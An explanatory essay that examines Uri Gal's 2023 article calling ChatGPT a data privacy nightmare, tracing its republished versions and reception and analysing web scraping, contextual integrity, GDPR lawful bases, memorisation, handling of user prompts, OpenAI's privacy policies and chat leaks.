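# Uri Gal's 2023 essay "ChatGPT is a data privacy nightmare" and its reception

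## What the essay said and how it spread

Uri Gal's *ChatGPT is a data privacy nightmare* argues that OpenAI built its chatbot from people's personal data without asking them, and that users hand over still more. The short opinion essay appeared in early February 2023 in The Conversation, a website where academics write for general readers. ChatGPT was then a little over two months old and had reached 100 million active users, and Google had just announced a rival called Bard. Gal is Professor of Business Information Systems at the University of Sydney Business School, where he studies how organisations adopt and use information systems.

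Gal called privacy a "much less discussed" side of ChatGPT. That was fair, though he was not the first to raise the issue. Alexa Johnson-Gomez (2023) had already written on 5 February, in *A "Living" AI*, a post for a University of Minnesota law journal, that data privacy was getting less attention than the fate of the college essay.

### Training, personal data and the GDPR

ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a program that essentially predicts the next word, as Winograd explains in *Loose-Lipped LLMs*. Developers build such a model in two stages. In the first, pre-training, the model receives a stretch of text and predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. The training software compares the prediction with the real text and slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make the correct token more likely next time. ChatGPT descends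 from GPT-3, a 2020 model with 175 billion parameters.

Wu, Duan and Ni (2023) point out in *Unveiling Security, Privacy, and Ethical Concerns of ChatGPT* that nobody has to label the text used for pretraining by hand. A developer can therefore use almost anything that anyone has written, and wants a great deal of it. About 60 per cent of GPT-3's training mix came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, according to the survey *ChatGPT in the Age of Generative AI and Large Language Models* (2023). The developer then fine-tunes the model with a much smaller set of examples and people's ratings of its answers, to turn it from a text predictor into something that responds to requests.

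Web pages are full of personal data, which means any information about an identified or identifiable person, whether or not it is secret. A signed product review counts, and so does a phone number its owner put online years ago.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, has applied since 2018. It requires an organisation to have a lawful basis before it uses personal data. Consent is one of six lawful bases. Another is legitimate interests, which allows use without consent when a real interest requires it and the person's rights do not outweigh that interest. People also have a right of access, which lets them find out whether an organisation holds data about them and obtain a copy, and a right to erasure (the "right to be forgotten"), which lets them have the data deleted under certain conditions. Wu and colleagues wrongly say that the GDPR requires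 consent, and the error matters here because much of Gal's case depends on the fact that nobody agreed to the use of their data.

### The argument

Gal begins by writing that OpenAI fed ChatGPT "some 300 billion words systematically scraped from the internet". Scraping is the automated copying of web pages in bulk. The text came from books, articles, websites and posts, and included personal information. Gal thinks that if someone has written a blog post, reviewed a product or commented on an article, there is a good chance the training data includes it. He infers this from the scale of the scraping and does not trace any particular person's post into the data.

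Gal then objects that nobody was asked whether OpenAI could use their data, which is hardly in dispute. He calls this "a clear violation of privacy", especially where the data are sensitive or could identify a person's family or location. He names no law that OpenAI broke at this point, so the phrase can be read as either a legal or a moral judgment. He also argues that using data that were already public can still breach contextual integrity, the idea that information should stay within the setting it came from.

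Gal next objects that OpenAI had no procedure for people to check whether it stored their personal information or to ask for its deletion. He describes this as a right guaranteed by the GDPR, but adds that ChatGPT's compliance was still under debate. The GDPR, a European law, is the only statute in the essay, and most of Gal's readers in Australia could not have invoked it. He argues that deletion matters most when the information is inaccurate or misleading, which he found happened regularly with ChatGPT.

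The essay then drifts from privacy to ownership and fairness. Gal reports that he prompted ChatGPT and got back the opening of a copyrighted novel. He then complains that OpenAI paid nothing to the individuals, website owners and companies whose material it took. He notes that the company had recently been valued at US$29 billion, more than double its 2021 valuation, and had just begun selling a subscription, ChatGPT Plus, that would contribute to an expected $1 billion in revenue by 2024. A novelist whose book turns up in a chatbot has lost control of a work, which is a different loss from having one's address passed around, and paying every blogger would not make the data collection any more private. Gal conflates the two by using the phrase "our data" for both the address and the novel.

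The second half of the essay concerns what users type into ChatGPT. A lawyer might ask it to review a draft divorce agreement, or a programmer might ask it to check some code. Gal states that this material is now "part of ChatGPT's database", that OpenAI can use it for further training, and that the chatbot can include it in answers to other people. He does not demonstrate that prompts are handled this way.

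Gal also lists data practices from OpenAI's privacy policy. The company collects IP addresses, browser types and settings, and records of what people do on its site, as well as information about their browsing over time and across other websites. It may also share personal information with unspecified third parties without telling the people concerned, which Gal finds alarming. His section heading calls the policy "flimsy", a word he never explains and that doesn't quite fit the permissive policy he describes.

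The essay's last section, headed "Time to rein it in?", ends by reminding readers that OpenAI is a private, for-profit company whose interests "do not necessarily align with greater societal needs". Gal doesn't answer the heading's question. He asks readers to be "extremely careful about what information we share with such tools", but he doesn't call for a ban, a new law, a regulatory investigation, a way to opt out, or payment for the people whose writing OpenAI used. His advice is sensible for prompts, but it doesn't address the scraping, which takes up most of the essay and had already happened before anyone read it. OpenAI did not respond to The Conversation's request for comment before the deadline.

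### Republication and the different versions

The essay spread quickly. The Indian newspaper Business Standard's reprint, *ChatGPT is a data privacy nightmare* (2023), is time-stamped 11:29 a.m. Indian time on 8 February, the same date as the University of Sydney's copy. On 9 February the legal research site LLRX listed the essay in its *Day archives* (2023) and credited Gal with raising a significant issue "not discussed in the current hype". The Fashion Law, a legal news site, published an edited version the same day as *ChatGPT is Raising Questions, Concerns on the Privacy Front* (2023). Gal's *ChatGPT Is a Data Privacy Nightmare* was on the finance and politics blog Naked Capitalism by 11 February, when readers were commenting on it. Route Fifty, a publication for American state and local officials, ran it as *ChatGPT is a data privacy nightmare* (2023) that month.

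Three more full copies, at the Australian technology news site InnovationAus, the South African site Stuff and the Indian news site Scroll.in, are undated. Scroll.in's editors changed "just yesterday", Gal's phrase for the announcement of Bard, to "just recently", so their copy probably ran some days later. They also replaced the closing heading, a question about reining ChatGPT in, with "Vigilance needed", which suits the text under it better. The research blog beSpacific excerpted the opening, and MobileSyrup, a technology news site, summarised the whole essay and credited Gizmodo with another reprint.

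A Creative Commons licence, a ready-made permission that lets anyone copy a work on stated terms without asking or paying, made this easy. Sydney Business Insights' *ChatGPT is a data privacy nightmare*, another University of Sydney reprint, ends with a note on the Attribution-NoDerivatives licence which that site uses for its own articles. It allows free republication online or in print if the republisher credits the author and doesn't alter the text. A reprint on such terms takes an editor a few minutes. The number of copies shows that editors expected the subject to interest their readers, but not that any of them checked the claims or agreed with them. Two of the copies come from Gal's own university.

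The Fashion Law's version is more revealing, because an editor there went through the text sentence by sentence for a legal readership. The editor cut "clear" from "a clear violation of privacy" and "alarmingly" from the passage on third parties, changed the "good chance" that a reader's blog post went into ChatGPT to "a chance", and added "in part" to the claim that personal data fuelled the AI race. The editor evidently thought that the essay claimed slightly too much, but left most of the argument intact.

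Some copies also have "textual integrity", an apparent slip, where others have "contextual integrity". The copyrighted novel Gal uses as an example is Peter Carey's *True History of the Kelly Gang* in some copies and Joseph Heller's *Catch-22* in others. The Conversation replaced the Carey example after it emerged that the screenshot did not show the book's actual text.

| Copy | Date | Term | Novel |
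|---|---|---|---|
| Business Standard | 8 February, 11:29 IST | textual | Kelly Gang |
| Route Fifty | February | textual | Kelly Gang |
| Stuff | undated | textual | Kelly Gang |
| The Fashion Law | 9 February | contextual | Kelly Gang |
| InnovationAus | undated | contextual | Kelly Gang |
| University of Sydney | 8 February | textual | Catch-22 |
| Scroll.in | undated | textual | Catch-22 |
| Naked Capitalism | by 11 February | contextual | Catch-22 |
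| Sydney Business Insights | undated | contextual | Catch-22 |

"Textual" almost certainly came first. The earliest timestamped copy has it, along with the Carey novel, while the copy with The Conversation's correction note has "contextual" and Heller. The steps in between are harder to reconstruct. All four combinations exist, but two corrections made one after the other could produce only three, so at least one republisher probably made a correction independently. The university's date doesn't help establish the order, because it records when the page went up and the text may have changed later.

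### What readers made of it

Most of those who passed the essay on did so without disputing it. *ChatGPT Is a Data Privacy Nightmare*, on the cybersecurity research site SoS-VO, summarizes the essay neutrally and attributes the claims to Gal throughout. However, Gal had called contextual integrity a fundamental principle "in legal discussions of privacy", and the summary calls it a key principle in privacy law, which is a much stronger claim. Langara College (2023), in staff guidance dated 28 April, repeated five of his points almost word for word, introducing them with "Uri Gal notes". It then raised the same concern about Turnitin, a plagiarism checker that keeps students' assignments in a database of more than a billion papers.

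MobileSyrup's writer did test ChatGPT. It produced a few paragraphs of *The Hobbit* on request, but a similar prompt for a page of *Dune* did not work. The writer does not report comparing the output with the printed *Hobbit*, a check that Gal's first example failed.

Privacy vendors reused the title. Anonyome's *6 Reasons Why ChatGPT is a Data Privacy Nightmare* rearranges Gal's points into a numbered list, misquotes his headline, and adds no new evidence about ChatGPT. It presents "flimsy" as a general opinion of OpenAI's policy, writing that the policy "is considered 'flimsy'". The post ends with an advertisement for the company's app, which splits a customer's online life among up to nine identities.

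Similar points appeared in the research literature within months, though it is hard to know whether Gal influenced them. In July 2023 Wu and colleagues, who do not cite him, worried that OpenAI might have used people's comments, blog posts and product reviews without proper consent. In October Ullah, Hassan and colleagues (2023) came closer to Gal's essay in *Privacy Preserving Large Language Models*. They give the figure of 300 billion words, tell readers that their own posts and reviews have very likely gone into ChatGPT, and warn that a for-profit company's interests may not be society's. Two of them work at Gal's university, the University of Sydney, but they credit the figure to an article in the magazine Science Focus, and these ideas were already common by that autumn.

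No substantial rebuttal of the essay, or later comment on it by Gal, has been found. The closest thing to a debate is on the blog Naked Capitalism. Its editor, who signs as Yves, introduced the essay by complaining of bots that "purloin" the site's posts and said that ChatGPT was engaged in "that sort of theft on a mass basis". She suggested calling it CheatGPT. As a publisher, she was objecting to the copying of articles, and much of the 75-comment thread is also about copyright, with long digressions on political bias and whether ChatGPT is intelligent at all.

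Some commenters pushed back. One asked how OpenAI's scraping was any worse than Google's, and someone replied that a search engine only indexes what is online, whereas ChatGPT generates new text from it. A second pointed out that human artists also learn by looking at copyrighted pictures, and that they break the law only when they produce a copy. Someone answered that "quantity has a quality all of its own". A third thought that credit bureaus and mobile phones were much bigger threats to privacy.

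The exchange most relevant to Gal's thesis was brief. A commenter called NN Cassandra argued that the model cannot hold all its training text verbatim, and that people who publish on the open internet should not get to choose who reads them. Another, Mo, replied that private details are not always put online by the person they belong to, and that an AI system could then spread them. Nobody answered Mo's first point, but NN Cassandra thought the second almost impossible, arguing that training discards such details. That was too confident. Ullah and colleagues describe earlier research in which Carlini and others recovered names, phone numbers and email addresses that a language model had picked up in training.

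## Personal data scraped for training: consent, context and deletion

Gal's case against scraping is easier to judge with an example. Suppose that in 2017 a woman in Ballarat reviewed a one-handed tin opener on a shop's website, signed with her full name and town, and mentioned that she had bought it for her husband after his stroke. Product reviews are ordinary training material, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026), which four Canadian regulators wrote.

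### From the web page to the model

Common Crawl's software visits the shop's site and copies the page, including the review, into its archive, which OpenAI downloads. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) describes how OpenAI prepared this data to train GPT-3. It took 41 monthly crawls from 2016 to 2019, kept the pages that most resembled a set of high-quality reference texts, and removed near-duplicates. Filtering cut 45 terabytes of compressed text to 570 gigabytes, a little over 1 per cent, and might well have removed a page of chatty tin-opener reviews.

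If the page was kept, it was used in pre-training like any other text. The model had to predict the woman's surname after her first name and her town after her surname, and each attempt slightly changed its weights (parameters). The chatbot usually reproduces nothing recognisable from the page. For example, someone who asks for a tin-opener review gets a new one in a similar style. But the chatbot can also reproduce the woman's name, her town and the mention of her husband's stroke.

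The "300 billion words" in Gal's essay matches a figure in the GPT-3 paper, but the paper gives it in tokens. By the usual rule of thumb, a token is about three quarters of an English word, so 300 billion tokens is roughly 225 billion words. The training mix was 60 per cent Common Crawl, 22 per cent WebText2 (a collection of linked web pages), 8 per cent each from two collections of books, and 3 per cent English Wikipedia. Some of this text was repeated because Brown and colleagues deliberately used the sources they thought better more often. Training covered Wikipedia 3.4 times but only 44 per cent of the filtered Common Crawl. The distinct text is roughly 240 billion tokens, or 180 billion words.

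It is also the wrong model. ChatGPT launched on GPT-3.5, and OpenAI told the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada that its training data ran to trillions of words, more than 99 per cent of them from publicly accessible sources. The mix had probably changed as well. *Data Mixture Inference* (2024) uses the models' tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens, to estimate that the data used to build GPT-3.5's tokenizer was 63 per cent computer code, against under 1 per cent for GPT-2's. This evidence is indirect, because a developer can build a tokenizer from one body of text and train the model on another.

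Gal overstated how much data GPT-3 was trained on and considerably understated the amount for ChatGPT. He wrote that there was a "good chance" a given reader's review had been used. That is doubtful for GPT-3, because a single page had to pass the filter and then fall in the 44 per cent of filtered text that the training run reached. It is more plausible for GPT-3.5, and anyone who had been posting for years almost certainly had something included.

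### The review in its context

Gal's argument that public data can still be private comes from Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology. In *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004), she argued that every social setting has norms about what information belongs there and norms about who may pass it on to whom, and that breaking either kind violates privacy, even in public. In later work she described any flow of information by its subject, sender, recipient and type, and by the terms on which it is passed on.

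| | On the shop's page | In training |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | The reviewer and her husband | The same two people |
| Sender | The reviewer, through the shop | Common Crawl, or OpenAI's own crawler |
| Recipient | People shopping for a tin opener | OpenAI, and possibly any user of the chatbot |
| Type of information | An opinion, a name, a town, an illness | The same, without the page around it |
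| Terms | A favour to other shoppers, which she can usually edit or take down | Bulk copying without notice, which she cannot undo |

The sender, the recipient and the terms all change. The terms probably matter most, because a reviewer who regrets mentioning her husband's stroke can remove it from the shop's page but not from a copy she doesn't know about. The husband's position was weak from the start, since his wife published his illness.

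Gal summarizes contextual integrity as requiring that information not be "revealed outside of the context in which it was originally produced". This is stricter than Nissenbaum's theory in one way and laxer in another. Under Gal's wording, a newspaper could not quote the review, but OpenAI could train on it as long as the chatbot never repeated it, because nobody would have revealed anything. Nissenbaum would count the transfer to OpenAI as an information flow that must itself be judged. She also allows a new practice to override existing norms if it serves important values well enough. A breach of contextual integrity is therefore a strong objection, but it still has to be weighed against the benefits of the technology, and Gal's essay does not do this.

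One objection is that anyone can read a public post. OpenAI made a careful version of this argument to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, citing an Alberta court's ruling that people who post without privacy settings expect search engines to index what they wrote. That seems right for search engines. A search result for a product review links to the review on the shop's own page, and if the reviewer deletes the review, the result eventually disappears too.

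The Canadian regulators explained how training is different. They accepted that people who post openly can expect less privacy, but not that they can expect none. The reviewer could not have foreseen in 2017 a use that hardly anyone had heard of, and her later edits would not change the scraped copy. Other people had posted much of the material without the subject's knowledge, as happened to the husband. The reply has force for the harmless part of the review, since it's hard to say how anyone suffers because a model was trained on an opinion about a tin opener, but it has much less force for the part about the stroke.

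### From "nobody asked" to "a clear violation"

The legal force of Gal's objection about missing consent depends on the country. Canadian privacy law generally requires consent, and Canadian regulators found that OpenAI had not validly obtained it. The GDPR, the law Gal cites, allows personal data to be processed on five lawful bases other than consent.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's national data protection authorities, issued *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* in December 2024 at Ireland's request. It confirms that no lawful basis ranks above another. A company may train on personal data under legitimate interests if it passes a three-step test.

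A legitimate interest must be lawful, clearly stated and real, not speculative. The EDPB gives the development of a conversational agent as an example, so OpenAI has little difficulty meeting this requirement.

The **necessity** test requires that the company have no less intrusive way to reach its goal. The EDPB suggests replacing real names and email addresses with fake ones, particularly in language model training, where the content of the data may not matter. A tin-opener review, for example, would teach a model just as much English under a false name. OpenAI argued in Canada that models need to learn how personal information fits into a sentence, but they could learn this just as well from invented surnames. OpenAI has since built a tool that masks private individuals' details before training. The Canadian regulators concluded that a less intrusive way to train GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 would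 have been available. That conclusion is a little hasty, because a tool that works now may not have been practical in 2021.

Under the balancing test, the person's interests and rights must not override the company's interest. The EDPB considers what people could reasonably expect, given the source of the data, their relationship with the company, and whether they know the data are online. These factors are close to Nissenbaum's questions. Large-scale, indiscriminate scraping counts against the company. The company can strengthen its case with safeguards beyond the legal minimum, such as a delay between collection and training so that people can object, an opt-out list, or the exclusion of websites that refuse scraping.

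The review is public and mostly trivial, which helps OpenAI's case. But the reviewer had no relationship with the company, received no notice, and had no realistic chance to object before the early models were trained. OpenAI would probably have struggled with the last two steps. A more careful company could have passed all three without asking for consent, so the lack of consent alone doesn't show that OpenAI violated the GDPR.

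Gal could have made a better legal argument from the GDPR, which prohibits the use of health data and other sensitive categories unless a specific exception applies. The EDPB does not analyse this rule, but it repeats a July 2023 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice that if a company collects data in bulk and cannot separate the sensitive items, one sensitive item with no exception makes the use of the whole set unlawful. One exception covers data that people have "manifestly" made public themselves, but the husband made nothing public. Any developer scraping the web would find the rule very hard to satisfy if it were applied strictly.

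In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR to settle the question of lawful basis. A new Article 88c, part of a package called the Digital Omnibus, would allow companies to use personal data to develop and operate AI on the basis of legitimate interests. The Council, which represents the member states, resisted at first. Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* reported that a draft of 15 April 2026 rejected the article, and Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) noted that the draft of 21 May also left it out. But on 21 October the Council agreed a position that restores the provision as Article 88bis.

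Critics and supporters disagree about how much this would change. According to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), companies often rely on legitimate interests already, though the legal ground is contested, and the article would write that practice into law. Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) reports that people would keep their right to object. The campaign group noyb thinks the change is far bigger. In *AI* (2026), it calls the change "digital expropriation" and argues that the text would presume that the company's interest prevails, while the safeguards it mentions apply anyway. If noyb is right, the balancing step would largely disappear, but if the article only confirms that companies can rely on legitimate interests, it adds little to what the EDPB has already accepted.

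None of this is law yet. According to Ströbele Romero (2026), in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*, the European Parliament expects to adopt its own position in February 2027, and its political groups were still far apart in early October. Parliament, Council and Commission must then negotiate a common text.

### Why deletion is hard

Suppose the reviewer now wants her review removed from ChatGPT. OpenAI can search its stored dataset for the text and delete it, which is worth doing because the company reuses its datasets to train new models. But deleting the text doesn't change any model that OpenAI has already trained.

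A trained model has no file on her. It consists of weights, which the training software adjusted in steps:

new weights = old weights − learning rate × gradient

The gradient measures how the prediction error over a batch of text would change with each weight, and the learning rate sets the size of the step. Brown and colleagues used batches of 3.2 million tokens, so an 80-token review supplied about 1/40,000 of one step out of more than 90,000. Every later step started from weights that the review had already slightly shifted. Nobody can subtract its contribution afterwards, and the only sure way to remove it is to retrain the model without it. Researchers are working on "unlearning" methods that need less computation, which the EDPB describes as techniques that "attempt to remove or suppress personal data".

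A model can be subject to data protection law even if it contains no file of personal data. The EDPB says that personal data may remain "absorbed" in the weights, and that a model counts as anonymous only if the chance of extracting such data is insignificant. If a company has trained a model unlawfully, an authority can order it to erase part or all of the dataset, or even the model, where that is proportionate.

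Gal wrote that OpenAI offered "no procedures" for checking or deleting personal information. This seems to have been right in practice for someone like the reviewer, who may never have opened an account. OpenAI did not introduce an online form for Europeans, including non-users, to object to their data being used for training until late April 2023, and it did so under pressure from the Italian regulator.

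The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada describes two substitutes for deletion that OpenAI now offers. People can ask the company to filter their details out of future training runs, and to remove them from ChatGPT's answers. For both, OpenAI must be able to link the information to the person who asks and to no one else, which is difficult if that person has a common name. The person must also know or suspect that the data are there. Removing details from answers does not change the model's weights. It can also be crude, because blocking a name affects everyone who shares it. In late 2024, users found that ChatGPT would not write the name "David Mayer", and OpenAI said that one of its tools had flagged the name by mistake.

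The masking tool is more promising because it works before training and doesn't depend on a request. OpenAI reported that it caught 98 to 99 per cent of the personal details in a public benchmark and wrongly flagged 3 to 6 per cent of the text samples. OpenAI produced these figures itself after tuning the tool on part of that benchmark, and it did not let the regulators examine its systems. Even a 1 per cent miss rate would leave many names in trillions of words. In the review, the tool should mask the woman's name so that the stroke is no longer linked to an identifiable person, which would remove most of the harm. But the tool came too late for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which OpenAI has since retired.

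### Memorised or made up

As evidence that ChatGPT reproduces its training text, Gal first used a screenshot of what was supposedly the opening of Peter Carey's *True History of the Kelly Gang*. The passages were not in the book. ChatGPT had made them up, and they read enough like Carey to convince Gal and his editors. The Conversation later replaced the example with one from Joseph Heller's *Catch-22*.

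The Carey text was a fabrication and the Heller text was offered as memorisation. Both come from predicting one token after another and can look equally convincing, so they can only be told apart by comparing the output with the source. When the output is about a person, the difference also determines the remedy. If ChatGPT repeats the reviewer's real address, it has disclosed personal data, and OpenAI can at least look for the source in its dataset. If it invents a criminal record for her, the dataset has no entry to erase. Gal writes that the right to erasure matters most when information is inaccurate, but deleting training data helps least when the information is made up.

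*Catch-22* is also a poor guide to whether a model will memorise a product review. People quote the novel's opening all over the web, so it appears many times in training data, and repetition is one of the main causes of memorisation. A model is much less likely to memorise a review that appears on only one page, unless other shops copy it.

Language models memorise personal data. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues recovered more than 10,000 distinct passages of training text from ChatGPT for about $200, as they report in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023). About 17 per cent of the outputs they checked contained memorised personal details such as phone numbers and email addresses. They were deliberately attacking the model, GPT-3.5, so ordinary users would not have seen personal details at that rate.

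More recent research helps to explain which details models retain. In *Hubble* (2025), Wei, Godbole and colleagues planted invented biographies and other test passages in the training data of models with up to 8 billion parameters. Memorisation depended on how often a passage appeared relative to the size of the dataset, and the models could forget passages that appeared only early in training. This is mildly reassuring for the reviewer, whose 80 tokens are now a tiny part of a much larger dataset, but less so for people whose details appear on hundreds of pages. Commercial models also still retain long stretches of well-known text. In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues got Claude 3.7 Sonnet to reproduce nearly all of the first Harry Potter novel, but got only about 4 per cent of it from OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

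Gal's complaints about copyright and payment fall outside privacy law, and court rulings on them have been mixed. In June 2025 two federal judges in California found that training on books was fair use in the cases before them, but one of them held that Anthropic's library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic later agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion. In November 2025 a Munich court ruled that OpenAI had infringed copyright because its models had memorised song lyrics. OpenAI pays some publishers for licences, but it told the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada that licensed material made up less than 1 per cent of the pre-training data for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

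## What happens to users' prompts

Gal wrote that a lawyer who pastes a draft divorce agreement into ChatGPT, or a programmer who pastes in code, may put sensitive information "in the public domain". That is the wrong term, because sending a document to a company does not publish it. But the lawyer may breach a duty of confidentiality as soon as she pastes in the draft, and the couple it describes never agreed to her sharing it.

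### Two prompts, step by step

Both texts go to OpenAI's servers, and the company saves them in the user's chat history. Under OpenAI's *Privacy policy* (June 2023), the company collects any personal information in prompts and uploaded files.

Saving a chat doesn't change the model. The software answers the lawyer by running the tokens of her draft through the model's weights, without changing them. Someone else who asks about divorce a minute later gets an answer from the same weights and has no access to her chat. Gal's statement that the agreement is now "part of ChatGPT's database" is true of the chat history, but the model does not look up other people's chats when it writes an answer.

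Someone may then read the chat. In early 2023, OpenAI warned in its ChatGPT FAQ that its trainers might review conversations, and asked users not to share anything sensitive. Gal doesn't mention this warning, though it would have helped his case. On a current help page, OpenAI says its staff and contractors may open a chat for four reasons: to investigate abuse or a security incident, to help a user or fix a fault, to handle legal matters, and, unless the user has opted out, to improve the models.

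In *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, Cox (2026) reported for the news site 404 Media that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to rate ChatGPT's replies to real prompts, partly to make it less sycophantic. The contractors may see whole conversations, but not usernames. OpenAI tries to remove personal details first, but it acknowledged that sensitive ones can get through. According to Constantin (2026), in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*, the contractors can also see a summary of what ChatGPT remembers about the user, which sometimes indicates where the person lives.

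A reviewer could read a particular chat, but this is unlikely, because ChatGPT has more than 900 million users and a few hundred reviewers can read only a tiny share of what they write. If a reviewer did open the divorce agreement, details such as a dental practice, three children and a house in a small town could identify the couple to anyone who knew them, even with the names missing. The programmer has less protection, because a tool that looks for personal details isn't designed to remove a company's pricing algorithm.

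OpenAI may also select the chat for fine-tuning. It told the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada that it had used a small subset of conversations to train GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. It separated these from users' accounts, used another company's filter to remove personal identifiers, and told its human trainers to leave out anything that could be personal information. The Canadian regulators found that the filter removed only part of what the law counts as personal information. It could miss opinions, such as the wife's opinion of her husband's drinking in the divorce agreement. The regulators still accepted that the measures together greatly reduced the risk and that this use of chats was proportionate, but they faulted how OpenAI had informed users.

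OpenAI has not published how many chats it selects. It used about 31,000 customer prompts in the final training stage of InstructGPT, a 2022 model whose training method ChatGPT largely adopted. If the first version of ChatGPT used a similar number, any particular divorce agreement was very unlikely to be among them. Later versions may have used far more prompts.

A selected prompt also affects the model differently from a scraped web page. Trainers write a good reply to it, or rank several replies from the model, and the training software adjusts the weights to make good replies more likely. Developers usually train the model on the reply, not the prompt, so it would mostly learn the parts of the agreement that the reply repeated. OpenAI has not said whether it trains ChatGPT this way.

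The agreement could turn up in a stranger's answer only if the model memorised it, which is unlikely for a text that appears once, and the stranger asked something that drew it out. A standard clause about pension rights might well appear, but it would come from the thousands of other agreements that contain it. No one has publicly confirmed a case of ChatGPT learning one user's confidential prompt in training and repeating it to another. The closest example is from January 2023, when Business Insider reported that an Amazon lawyer had warned staff not to give ChatGPT confidential information after seeing answers that closely resembled existing company material. The resemblance could easily have been coincidence, since programmers often solve the same problem in the same way.

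Gal is correct that prompts "can" appear in answers to other people, but he presents this as a direct result of storing them. Several other things would have to happen first, and most are improbable.

OpenAI now erases a deleted chat within 30 days, unless it has to keep the chat for security or legal reasons or has already separated it from the user's account. Separating a chat from the account makes it harder to connect the agreement to the lawyer, but it probably also means that OpenAI cannot find the text when she wants it erased.

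### The privacy policy then and now

Gal's summary of OpenAI's privacy policy was mostly accurate, judging by the version of June 2023, four months after his essay. That version covers the technical data he listed, from IP addresses to activity on the site. In it, OpenAI reserved the right to pass users' data to third parties "without further notice" unless the law required notice. Gal was partly right to call these third parties unspecified. OpenAI named no companies, but it listed the categories: suppliers such as hosting firms, parties to a sale or merger, authorities and others for legal or security reasons, and affiliates. Suppliers could use the data only on OpenAI's instructions.

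Nothing in the June version matches his claim that OpenAI gathered information about people's browsing over time and across other websites. California law requires websites to disclose whether other parties may track visitors in this way, and the statute's wording is nearly the same as Gal's. He was most likely paraphrasing a standard disclosure that OpenAI later removed. Such disclosures are common on American websites and show little about how much tracking takes place.

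OpenAI's *US privacy policy*, updated on 10 September 2026, no longer contains the phrase about further notice, and it both explains and permits much more. Users can now connect their phone's address book, which gives OpenAI the contact details of people who have never used ChatGPT. OpenAI shows advertisements to users of the free version and of Go, a low-cost subscription, and may receive information from advertisers about users' purchases. It shares limited information with some marketing partners to promote its own products. According to askhoma's repost, *OpenAI Enables Marketing Cookies by Default for Free ChatGPT Users*, WIRED found marketing cookies switched on by default for free users but not on the two paying accounts it checked. OpenAI says it does not sell users' data or share their conversations with advertisers.

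The rules on training have changed less. When Gal wrote, ChatGPT had no setting for opting out of training, but OpenAI added one on 25 April 2023. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, updated in March 2026, the company may still train on chats from personal accounts unless the user opts out, and the opt-out covers only new conversations. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Project Lily* that users cannot check whether OpenAI respects their choice.

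| Type of use | Training on chats | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Free and Go | Yes, unless the user opts out | Advertising |
| Plus and Pro | Yes, unless the user opts out | No advertising under the current policy |
| Temporary chat in a personal account | No, unless the user saves the chat | OpenAI may keep a copy for up to 30 days |
| Business, Enterprise, Edu and Healthcare | No, unless the organisation opts in | Administrators of business accounts may read the content |
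| API, which developers use to build on OpenAI's models | No, unless the customer opts in | The customer's agreement governs the data |

A lawyer who pays for Plus therefore gets no more protection from training than someone who pays nothing. She would be better off with an account from her firm, although her employer could then read the chats. Some organisations, including those on Enterprise, can also decide how long OpenAI keeps their data.

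### How chats have got out

On 20 March 2023, less than six weeks after the essay appeared, OpenAI took ChatGPT offline because some users could see the titles of strangers' conversations in their sidebar, and possibly the first message of a stranger's new conversation. The bug was in open-source software that fetched data from Redis, a fast temporary store. If a user's request was cancelled at the wrong moment, the requested data stayed in the connection, and the next request could receive it. OpenAI said the bug might also have exposed the names, email addresses, billing addresses and last four card digits of 1.2 per cent of the Plus subscribers active during a nine-hour window. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, cited the incident when it acted against ChatGPT at the end of the month.

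Gal had predicted that one user's text would reach another through training, but the bug leaked it directly from stored records. A lawyer's chat title, such as "Divorce agreement review", could have appeared on a stranger's screen even if OpenAI had never trained on the chat. Gal had not mentioned software faults or hacking, though he described the danger more accurately in his loose phrase about a database than in his explanation.

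Gal's example of a programmer proved to be a good one. That same March, according to Korean press reports, employees in Samsung's semiconductor division pasted source code into ChatGPT twice and a meeting transcript once, within weeks of getting permission to use it. Samsung banned ChatGPT and similar tools on company devices in May. Nobody showed that the code had reached another user. The company was worried because its secrets were now on another firm's servers, where it could not easily retrieve or delete them. That is reason enough to follow Gal's advice to be careful with prompts.

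In July 2025, private ChatGPT conversations began appearing in Google searches. Users can share a chat by creating a link to it, and OpenAI had added a tick box that let search engines find the linked chat. Fast Company found nearly 4,500 of these conversations, some of them about mental health or relationships. The users had ticked the box, though many had evidently not understood what it did. OpenAI removed the option within days and worked to get the pages out of search results, but others had already made copies. The chats had become public, as Gal feared, through a sharing feature that did not exist when he wrote.

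The New York Times is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, and in May 2025 a federal magistrate judge in New York ordered the company to preserve output logs it would otherwise have deleted, in case they contained evidence. For several months, OpenAI had to keep chats that users believed they had erased, including temporary ones. The order covered Free, Plus, Pro and Team accounts and much of the API, but not Enterprise or Edu. OpenAI's duty to keep new data ended on 26 September 2025, a change the judge approved in October. The logs it had already saved remained available for the case.

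The parties then disputed a sample of 20 million chats with identifying details removed. In January 2026, a district judge confirmed that OpenAI must give the sample to the other side's lawyers, who are not allowed to publish the chats. OpenAI had drawn the sample from December 2022 to November 2024, so it could include chats from the month in which Gal wrote. Gal had also complained in his essay that OpenAI took copyrighted work without paying, but he did not anticipate that a lawsuit over this would put users' chats at risk.

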